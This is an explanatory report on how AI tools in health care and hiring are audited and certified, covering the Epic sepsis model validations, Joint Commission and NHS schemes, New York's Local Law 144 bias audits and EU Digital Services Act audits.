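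| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 500 | 100 |
| Errors that doctors notice | 300 | 60 |
| Errors that doctors report | 30 | 30 |
| Errors that nobody notices | 200 | 40 |

Both suppliers receive 30 reports, even though tool A makes five times as many errors. The number of reports is the product of four quantities:

reports = notes × error rate × share noticed × share of noticed errors reported

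The supplier knows how many notes and reports there are, but it can't work out the error rate from them because it doesn't know the last two shares. Trends in reports are no easier to interpret. If the doctors who use tool A became less careful and noticed only 30% of its errors, unnoticed errors would rise from 200 to 350, but reports would fall from 30 to 15 and the supplier could announce that complaints had halved.

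The remedy is to combine the reports with a blinded review of a random sample. Suppose clinicians who don't know which drafts led to reports check 300 drafts from each hospital against the recordings. On average they would find errors in 15 drafts from tool A and three from tool B, even though the two tools looked identical in the reports. With exactly those results, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of drafts with errors would be about 2.8% to 8.1% for A and 0.2% to 2.9% for B.

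The auditor can also use the sample to estimate what share of errors clinicians report. If tool A makes errors in 5% of 10,000 drafts, the 30 reports represent 6% of its errors. For tool B the figure is 30%. To estimate how many errors doctors notice, the auditor can check the signed versions of the 15 faulty drafts. If doctors had corrected nine of them, the estimate would be 60%, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%.

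Clinicians' reports are still useful for deciding what to test. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking heart specialists recall that their tool turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and another drug, nebivolol, into a statement that the patient reported no fun. An auditor might never have thought to test for such errors, but after reading these two reports could stage consultations that mention the 50 drugs the clinic prescribes most often.

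A clinician's report needs enough detail for somebody else to reproduce the fault. *From model failure to system harm* proposes that reports on health care AI should record the product and version, the clinical setting, the input and output, what the user did next and how serious the event was. It also proposes counting how often people used the system, where possible. Without that count, a hospital that uses the notes tool for every visit will look worse than one that uses it once a week. Most doctors won't fill in so many fields, but software could add the version, time and draft automatically when a doctor presses the button.

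### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model before outsiders had properly tested how well it worked. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems, released the model in 2018. It calculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes and could alert staff. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

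In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It generated alerts for 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those patients (about 12%) had sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, and these were the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

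The two sets of figures differed mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model had in effect learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

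A later Michigan study of the same model supports this explanation. According to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review, accuracy was 87% when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay, but fell to 53% when they used only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data reflected doctors' suspicions of sepsis.

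Users would have found this fault very hard to see. A doctor who received a sepsis alert just after ordering a blood culture could easily have taken the alert as a sign that the model worked. Override records would have revealed the many false alarms but not the 1,709 missed cases, because in those cases the model raised no alert to override. The researchers had to go through all the patients' records to find them.

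There is little evidence of what users thought of the model. In its summary of the 2021 result, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute wrote that the model was less effective than Michigan's doctors had originally thought. The published accuracy figures do not include a survey of those doctors, so nobody can say how far their impressions differed from the model's performance.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It had begun work in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, so the criticism can't have been the original reason. The new version uses a different kind of model, which each hospital can train on its own patients. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic also adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis.

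The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it to their own data. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original, so most flagged patients still did not have it. The score threshold for this setting ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

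Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested the new version before showing its predictions to any clinician. This kind of silent test prevents the alerts from influencing the treatment that researchers later use to decide who had sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 for the same model on the same 198,494 visits, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. A supplier that chose the definition after seeing the results could pick the one that gave the highest AUC.

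The new version's better results do not help hospitals that keep the original. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original, while 95 used the new version. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the alerts saved lives, but they show that outsiders can measure how a product performs at several hospitals, and that a hospital can run such a test before its staff form any impression of the product.

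### Where feedback enters an ISO/IEC 42001 audit

Clinicians' feedback is most likely to reach an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor through the supplier's monitoring records. The standard requires the supplier to monitor results but doesn't prescribe how to collect doctors' opinions. An auditor can ask how many drafts doctors rated, how many they ignored, and whether the supplier compared the ratings with an independent review. If the supplier's only target is an average rating of 4.5 stars, the auditor can question whether that rating measures what the supplier claims to control.

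An auditor can use complaints to test the supplier's log independently, by checking whether it includes the errors that a hospital reported. A log with no complaints deserves closer scrutiny than one with 30. The tool could be excellent, but the hospitals' reports could also be stopping at their own IT departments.

At a surveillance visit, the auditor can compare feedback from before and after each update. If the certifier and the supplier use doctors' corrections to decide when to hold an extra audit, a sudden fall in corrections should prompt one as well as a rise, since a fall may mean that doctors have stopped checking. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring both heavily edited and unedited notes for changes in vigilance.

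Recordings may no longer exist when the auditor arrives. In the Hawaii trial, the supplier deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days. An auditor who came once a year could check only the last month's drafts against what people had said. The hospital and supplier could keep a small random sample from each month for longer, if patients consent and privacy law allows it.

ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42006 and the general standard for certifiers do not appear to require an auditor to interview clinicians, although the general standard does require interviews. Hospital certification programmes may have their own monitoring rules. When the client is a hospital that uses the notes tool, doctors carry out the process under audit, so an auditor would struggle to assess it without talking to them. When the client is the supplier, the doctors work for its customers, so the auditor can interview the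 supplier's help desk and medical staff without meeting anyone who signs a note.

An auditor who does want to interview doctors should choose them from the full list of users, because a supplier tends to suggest satisfied customers. The list should include people who have stopped using the tool or rarely use it. In Hawaii, only 45 of the 79 clinicians used the tool for at least 60% of their notes. The other 34 may have had little need for it, or they may have noticed something in its drafts that the frequent users missed.

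## How are hospitals certified for their use of AI?

A hospital chooses which AI tool drafts its doctors' notes, trains the doctors to check the drafts and decides how to handle their complaints. Some inspection bodies therefore examine how hospitals manage AI, whether or not anyone has examined the supplier. In the United States, this work builds on decades of private hospital inspection, much of it by the Joint Commission, a non-profit founded in 1951.

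American hospitals use the word "accreditation" differently from the ISO system. A hospital accreditor inspects the hospital itself, as a certification body inspects its client. The nearest counterpart to UKAS is the government agency that approves the accreditor.

### Why hospitals need to satisfy an accreditor

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions of participation. Under section 1865 of the Social Security Act, a hospital can show that it meets them by passing an inspection by a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Each accreditor must give reasonable assurance that its requirements are at least as strict as Medicare's, as CMS explained when it approved the Joint Commission's programme for rural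 health clinics.

Accreditation is technically voluntary, because a hospital can ask for a state inspection instead. But a hospital that loses its accreditation must pass a state inspection or risk losing its Medicare payments, on which most hospitals depend.

Medicare's conditions of participation do not require a hospital to hold an AI certificate, so a hospital can fail a review of its AI, or never apply for one, without losing Medicare payments for that reason. The conditions do require accurate medical records. If an ordinary inspector found that patients' notes described examinations that never took place, the hospital could be in trouble whether a doctor or a language model had written them.

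### From guidance to a certificate

The Joint Commission (2025), which accredits or certifies more than 23,000 health care organisations and programmes, announced in June 2025 that it would develop AI guidance and a certification with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. The two organisations published the guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, in September. It is not binding, but the lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, advise hospitals and developers to consider tracking the emerging consensus. An accreditor could later add voluntary criteria to its ordinary inspections.

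The Joint Commission launched the certification in early June 2026, a week after CHAI published "playbooks" on how to put the guidance into practice. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists five areas:

- governance
- data management
- reduction of risk and bias
- monitoring, evaluation and validation of safety and effectiveness
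- transparency, education and training

The Joint Commission's certification programme is for US hospitals, critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural ones) and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Fierce Healthcare reported that any health care organisation may apply, even one the Joint Commission does not accredit. Neither outlet gave a price or said how long the certificate lasts.

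The Joint Commission does not validate or certify individual AI products under this programme. A certified hospital may use a notes tool that nobody outside the supplier has tested, and the supplier has no grounds for calling its tool "Joint Commission certified".

Reviewers may check whether a hospital has written down the permitted and prohibited uses of its AI tools and has a plan for dealing with bias, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). Two Joint Commission executives, Ken Grubbs and William Walders, told Healthcare Dive that a hospital must also keep some kind of register of its AI products, track changes to them and monitor their performance. Beyond such principles, hospitals have a lot of freedom. When a hospital asked whether the AI in its laundry's washing machines needed oversight, Walders answered, "It's up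 to you", though he himself would have decided it didn't. AI that drafts notes would be harder to exempt from oversight, because the 2025 guidance explicitly covers clinical documentation.

The Joint Commission considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI governance body but decided against it because one person may hold several jobs in a small hospital. It made further changes after asking hospitals how much work the certification would involve. A rural clinic now has a realistic chance of passing, but two certified hospitals may check the same note-taking tool with very different levels of thoroughness.

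### What the first review looked like

Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, announced in July 2026 that it was the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification. No other organisation appears to have announced one by early December. In *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026), the network's medical informatics chief says it had been refining its AI governance for years. The certificate may therefore reflect Hackensack's existing practices more than any improvements it made to pass.

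The review used "tracers", a method from ordinary hospital inspections. Joel Klein, Hackensack's chief digital and information officer, described it in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026):

1. The reviewer chose an AI tool from the network's inventory.
2. The reviewer asked for everything associated with it, including the supplier's contract, the data Hackensack had used to evaluate the tool, its risk rating and the steps taken to introduce it.
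3. The reviewer then asked staff whether and how they used the tool. An emergency nurse said they treated its output as another data point, like a white blood cell count.

Klein's description is useful, though it comes from an executive of the organisation that passed. The reviewer, not the hospital, picked the tool, which made it harder for the hospital to prepare a single tool for the review. Talking to staff could also reveal that doctors sign drafts without reading them, which the hospital's written policy would not show. Klein did not mention any test of the tool's output.

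The method depends on a complete inventory. If a department has started using a notes tool without telling anyone, the reviewer can't choose it from the list. An auditor could look for such gaps by comparing the inventory with the hospital's software invoices and asking doctors what they use.

A reviewer may not examine a tool even if it is listed. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, Mara Lederman, chief operating officer of Signal1, which sells software for managing hospital AI, described health systems growing from 50 tools to 100 and then 300. A reviewer who picks three tools at random from a list of 100 has a 3% chance of picking any given one.

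In its separate certification for the use of health data, the Joint Commission can certify a corporate hospital group after reviewing a sample of its hospitals. If it does the same for AI, a certified group may include hospitals that no reviewer has visited.

### What hospitals should do about errors

The 2025 guidance is the best public indication of how the Joint Commission expects hospitals to find and handle AI errors. It is not the certification standard, and most of it is recommendations worded with "should".

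Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask how the supplier tested it and checked it for bias, and whether the supplier will validate or adjust it on a sample that resembles the hospital's setting. For example, a supplier that tested its notes tool only on quiet consultations in English might have to show how it performs when a patient speaks through an interpreter.

Joint Commission and CHAI recommend regularly testing an AI tool's performance once it is in use, including by comparing its output with known values. They also want hospitals and suppliers to agree on how to tell each other about problems and updates, since a model change might call for an unplanned check. A hospital with such an agreement would not have to wait for the supplier's next ISO/IEC 42001 surveillance audit to learn that the tool had a new language model.

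How often a hospital should check an AI tool depends on the risk. Tools that inform or drive clinical decisions need more frequent checks, while those that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks" can be checked periodically. This probably underestimates the risk of a tool that writes clinical notes, because doctors base later treatment on those notes. A hospital could instead set each tool's schedule by the worst error it could plausibly make.

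If an AI tool causes harm or nearly does, the hospital should record the event in its ordinary incident system and send details that do not identify the patient to an independent organisation that can share the lessons. The reporting is "blinded", meaning that other hospitals do not learn who reported the event. A fault that appears once in each of 20 hospitals may look like bad luck to each, but an organisation with all 20 reports could see the pattern. ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, expanded its reporting network to cover AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

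Such a network receives only the errors that clinicians notice and report, which may be a small share of the total. The guidance keeps outside reporting voluntary, partly to avoid "stifling regulatory burden". None of the certification's five headings mentions reports to outside bodies, although a reviewer could ask about them when examining how a hospital monitors safety.

### How URAC and the NHS do it

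URAC, another US health care accreditor, launched an accreditation in 2025 for both users and developers of AI. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) has requirements specifically for AI tools that draft notes. The schemes differ in whom they examine and what happens if the result is bad.

| Scheme | What it examines | Examiner | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital accreditation | The hospital's care and safety | A private accreditor that CMS has approved | State inspection, and possible loss of Medicare payments |
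| Joint Commission AI certification | How the hospital manages AI | The Joint Commission | No certificate |
| URAC AI accreditation | How a developer or user manages AI | URAC | No accreditation |
| NHS supplier registry | The supplier's evidence about its notes tool | The supplier, with a completeness check by NHS England | No listing, which could cost it sales |
| NHS safety standard for deployers | How the hospital controls the risks of the tool | The hospital, though inspectors may ask about the tool | Possible action by the care regulator |

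URAC's accreditation has separate modules for developers and users of AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*, so both the supplier of the notes tool and a hospital that uses it could apply. URAC (2026) announced the first three accredited organisations on 3 August, and a later headline on its website put the total at eight. But URAC warns that its accreditation does not certify legal compliance or that an AI system is safe and effective, so a hospital that sees the seal on a notes tool's website still needs to ask for test results.

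The American College of Radiology will test another scheme, an AI accreditation for radiology facilities, at ten sites in 2027, according to Jeffries (2026) in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*.

The NHS has stricter rules for AI note-taking tools, even those that are not medical devices. On 29 July 2026 the UK's medicines and devices regulator confirmed that some products fall outside device law if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. But according to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a summarising tool with an option to suggest diagnoses is a device even if its label mentions only administrative use.

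The tool has to meet clinical safety standards whether or not it counts as a medical device. The supplier must examine the safety of its product under DCB0129, while DCB0160 requires the hospital to write a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the tool is safe enough to use), a log of hazards and a plan for monitoring them. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* adds that hospitals should collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, audit clinical documentation, and confirm that the tool works for people with different accents. A pilot can last no more than four months and does not exempt the supplier from the rules.

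The NHS also keeps a registry of suppliers of AI note-drafting tools, which had 30 names in October 2026. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete, so a listing does not mean that a product has been approved. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* leaves "all assurance and decision-making" to the local NHS organisation.

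The Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator, may check whether a hospital has deployed such technology safely, trained its staff and set up incident reporting. It can restrict or cancel a provider's registration, so an English hospital has more to lose from managing the notes tool badly than an American hospital does from failing an AI certification. But the NHS rules do not require an independent body to compare drafts with recordings. The hospital writes its own safety case, and an inspector may never ask to see it.

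An English hospital could use its purchase contract for an AI tool to secure the access an outside auditor would need. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS leaders, NHS England expects contracts to include rights to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the AI model changes. Joint Commission and CHAI also recommend audit rights, but only over how suppliers use patient data, so an American hospital would have to negotiate access to error logs separately.

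### The dispute over the Coalition for Health AI

CHAI originally wanted to have products tested before hospitals bought them. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs" to examine AI tools, and its chief executive, Brian Anderson, later spoke of about 30 labs. Such a lab could have measured the notes tool's error rate once and shared the result with many hospitals. The Biden administration promoted the idea, and two federal health officials sat on CHAI's board without a vote.

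The plan met opposition in Congress and the technology industry. In June 2024 Republican lawmakers warned the FDA against "outsourcing" to an organisation that did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. The venture capital firm a16z argued that companies such as Google and Microsoft could use CHAI to control who entered the market. As an investor in start-ups, a16z has an interest in making that argument, but the conflict of interest is real, because a lab's backers might compete with the companies whose products it tests.

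CHAI dropped the labs in early 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals cared more about monitoring AI after they had bought it. One well-resourced hospital was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI was slow to explain the change, and in June 2025 Anderson was still telling members that the labs were "not dead". The shift to governance helps explain why the resulting certification assesses hospitals but does not test products.

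That October, Jim O'Neill, then the deputy health secretary, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, attacked CHAI in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They accused the Biden administration of "regulatory outsourcing" to the group, which large technology companies and hospital systems had built and funded. They wrote that their department would not let CHAI or any other private group act as "an implicitly government-backed regulator". The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called CHAI a potential "regulatory cartel". O'Neill also said that nobody should feel compelled to submit work "for the analysis of their competitors", according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*.

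Anderson replied in a letter to members that "CHAI has no regulatory mission or role", according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review. He described CHAI's work as voluntary and later said the government had requested its meetings with officials. Microsoft and Amazon left after the attack, but Anderson said no health care provider had.

Anderson is right that CHAI has no legal power to keep a product off the market, but this does not fully answer O'Neill's complaint that start-ups felt they had to join to compete. O'Neill attributed this to unnamed people in the industry, which is weak evidence. The certification gives CHAI some indirect influence, because hospitals can prepare for it with CHAI's playbooks and the guidance recommends CHAI's "model card", a standard summary of an AI product's uses, risks and limits. A hospital that demands this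 card from every supplier could disadvantage a five-person company, though filling in a form is a much smaller burden than submitting a product to a competitor's laboratory.

O'Neill and Makary also objected to paying for any regulatory model that they could not "hold accountable" on taxpayers' behalf. Yet their department relies on private accreditors to decide which hospitals Medicare can pay. It keeps some control over these accreditors by approving each one for a limited period and comparing its requirements with Medicare's. No federal agency appears to oversee the Joint Commission's AI certification in this way.

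## What happened where the law required outside audits?

New York City and the European Union both require independent audits of some software under laws that don't use the EU AI Act's high-risk list to decide what they cover. New York's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The EU's Digital Services Act applies to the largest online platforms and search engines, including the recommender systems that choose what their users see. Neither law covers the notes tool, but they are the best available evidence of what might happen if a law required audits of it.

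### Who has to commission an audit in New York

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

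A tool is covered if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the department's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers rent the same software for ranking CVs. One interviews the top ten names, and the other treats the ranking as one of five equally important factors. Only the first needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool is covered, and a rejected applicant has no formal way to challenge that decision.

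There is no exam, licence or accreditation for auditors, but the rules do define independence. The auditor may not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and during the audit may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor or have a material financial interest in either. This definition seems to exclude an employer's own staff, yet *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that some employers did early audits in-house, on the grounds that another department counted as independent.

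### How the impact ratio works

The audit compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not cover age or disability. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor works out what share of each group the tool selected, then compares that share with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the tool advances 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the selection rates are 40% and 28%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.70. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 does not adopt this rule or set any other pass mark. The employer can publish the 0.70 ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

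A reader also needs to know how many people applied. Even if the tool treated men and women alike, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time with 100 applicants in each group, but very rarely with 1,000.

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a large difference between the groups' interview rates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

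The rules set the formula but leave much of the audit to the auditor's judgment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the auditor decides how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor can also leave out data from certain periods as long as the published summary discloses this.

### Few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 and spend up to 30 minutes per employer looking for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found reports from 18 of 391 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

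The lack of a report does not show that the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover the tools they used. An employer could also have commissioned an audit and kept the result private, or posted it where no student found it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for an outsider's inability to tell these cases apart. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

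The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so we can infer little from it about warehouses or restaurants. The search also took place only a few months after enforcement began, but a longer search did not find many more. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports, some from vendors that the law does not require to publish. The reports contained 116 audits, counting each tool and type of job separately. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit.

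Employers had a reason to withhold bad results. In the reports that the Cornell study collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

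The law does not protect an employer that publishes a poor ratio from being sued over it. Wright and colleagues calculated that the theoretical maximum fine for failing to publish is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and argued that a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Their argument relied partly on the threat of federal enforcement. That threat has probably weakened since April 2025, when President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

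### What the published audits were worth

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits in their collection contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is a share of audits, while the Cornell study's figure of nine in 386 is a share of individual ratios. Those 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If low ratios occurred at random at that rate, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one. Neither study can show how common low ratios are in tools that nobody reported on.

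Missing data make even the published ratios uncertain. Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Several were missing it for far more applicants than they had it for. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues asked what would happen if all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. If *s* of the *n* known members of the group were selected, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

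*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the tool selected 34 of 100 known Black applicants, and the highest rate for any group was 40%. The reported impact ratio is 0.85. If another 50 unidentified applicants were all Black and all rejected, the selection rate would fall to 22.7% and the ratio to 0.57. If the tool had selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.4. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that their assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that unidentified applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

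The rules also allow auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the Cornell study, employers omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Leaving them out is statistically defensible, because a ratio based on six people means very little, but applicants from these groups learn nothing from the audit.

Some audits had little to do with how anyone used the tool. An auditor may use "test data" if there are too few real applications, and 16% of the reports did. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which will usually produce ratios near 1 however biased the tool is. In another report, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

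Even audits based on real applications could be hard to connect to a particular employer, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, for example, seemed to share some results for tools from the vendor HireVue. An applicant to one of these companies could not tell how much of the data came from it, which matters because employers can set different cut-offs for the same tool.

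The law also required yearly audits, but Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had posted the new report at the old web address, erasing the earlier one. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

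Three firms produced more than half of the reports: Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group with 20% each, and BABL AI with 16%.

### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's aims but thought the law did not work well. They often complained that the employer must commission the audit, while the vendor that rents out the tool usually holds the data. The city's power over employers does not extend to vendors based elsewhere. One auditor described the vendor as "our only adversarial or third party". Others ran into confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors.

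When auditors did get data, the data were sometimes poor. Some clients did not record applicants' race or sex, and believed this meant their tools could not be biased. Auditors described the practice of guessing applicants' backgrounds from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female.

Auditors could also choose data that made a client look good. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but denied doing so. The interviews do not establish whether any auditor did this, and the public summary might not reveal it.

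The interviewees did see some benefits in preparing for an audit, which forced some companies to write down for the first time what their AI systems did and gave staff a reason to ask questions about them. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers had stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, and one employer told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Avoiding the tools reduces the number of biased algorithms in use, but it may not reduce discrimination, because nobody has to audit the recruiters who read the CVs instead.

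The researchers approached 42 people, partly through their own contacts, and some auditors with published reports declined to take part. Some of the researchers had also belonged to organisations that commented on the draft rules, so they had already taken a position on the law they criticised. However, the problems with data and scope also appear in the published audits.

### Nobody was checking

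Employers post the audits on their own websites, but the city does not collect them, and the department relies mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

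The Comptroller's staff posed as members of the public and called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools. Three-quarters of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. On this evidence, the department could not treat the very low number of complaints it received as a sign that employers were complying.

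The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The department did not use its enforcement workbook for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, though both were available.

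The city had picked the 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, some of whose staff worked on *Auditing the Audits*. In effect, it relied on volunteers to find the audits. Every company on the lists had published something, so the review could not find an employer that had ignored the law altogether.

Sources disagree on whether the department may look for violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt, summarising the Comptroller's findings, say that the law allows this but the department rarely does it. In its response, the department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints, which supports the second view.

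The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of published audits, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations in other ways. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and so has an interest in telling employers to expect tougher enforcement.

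The city has since gained more capacity to enforce the law. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner around the start of 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) also describes the city's strategy as enforcing laws it already has. But Levine seems to have spent much of his first year on pricing and subscriptions, and it is too early to say how much of the new capacity will go to Local Law 144.

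### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is much clearer about who needs an audit. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and publishes the list. A company that disagrees has to object publicly, as Zalando and Amazon did by challenging their designations in court. The EU's General Court rejected both challenges in 2025.

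Under Article 37, each designated service must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service has met the Act's duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising and the protection of minors, and any commitments it has made under the Act's codes of conduct. Several duties concern recommender systems. The platform must explain the main factors that determine what users see, offer at least one version of each system that does not rely on profiling, and assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create.

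The Act regulates auditors in more detail than New York's law does. They need proven expertise in risk management, technical competence and professional ethics. They may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. They may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. As in New York, no public body has to approve them first.

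The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer questions. It may not obstruct or unduly influence the work. The duty to be audited falls on the company that runs the recommender system, so the auditor does not usually have to persuade a reluctant vendor to cooperate, a major problem in New York. If the auditor cannot examine something, the report must explain why.

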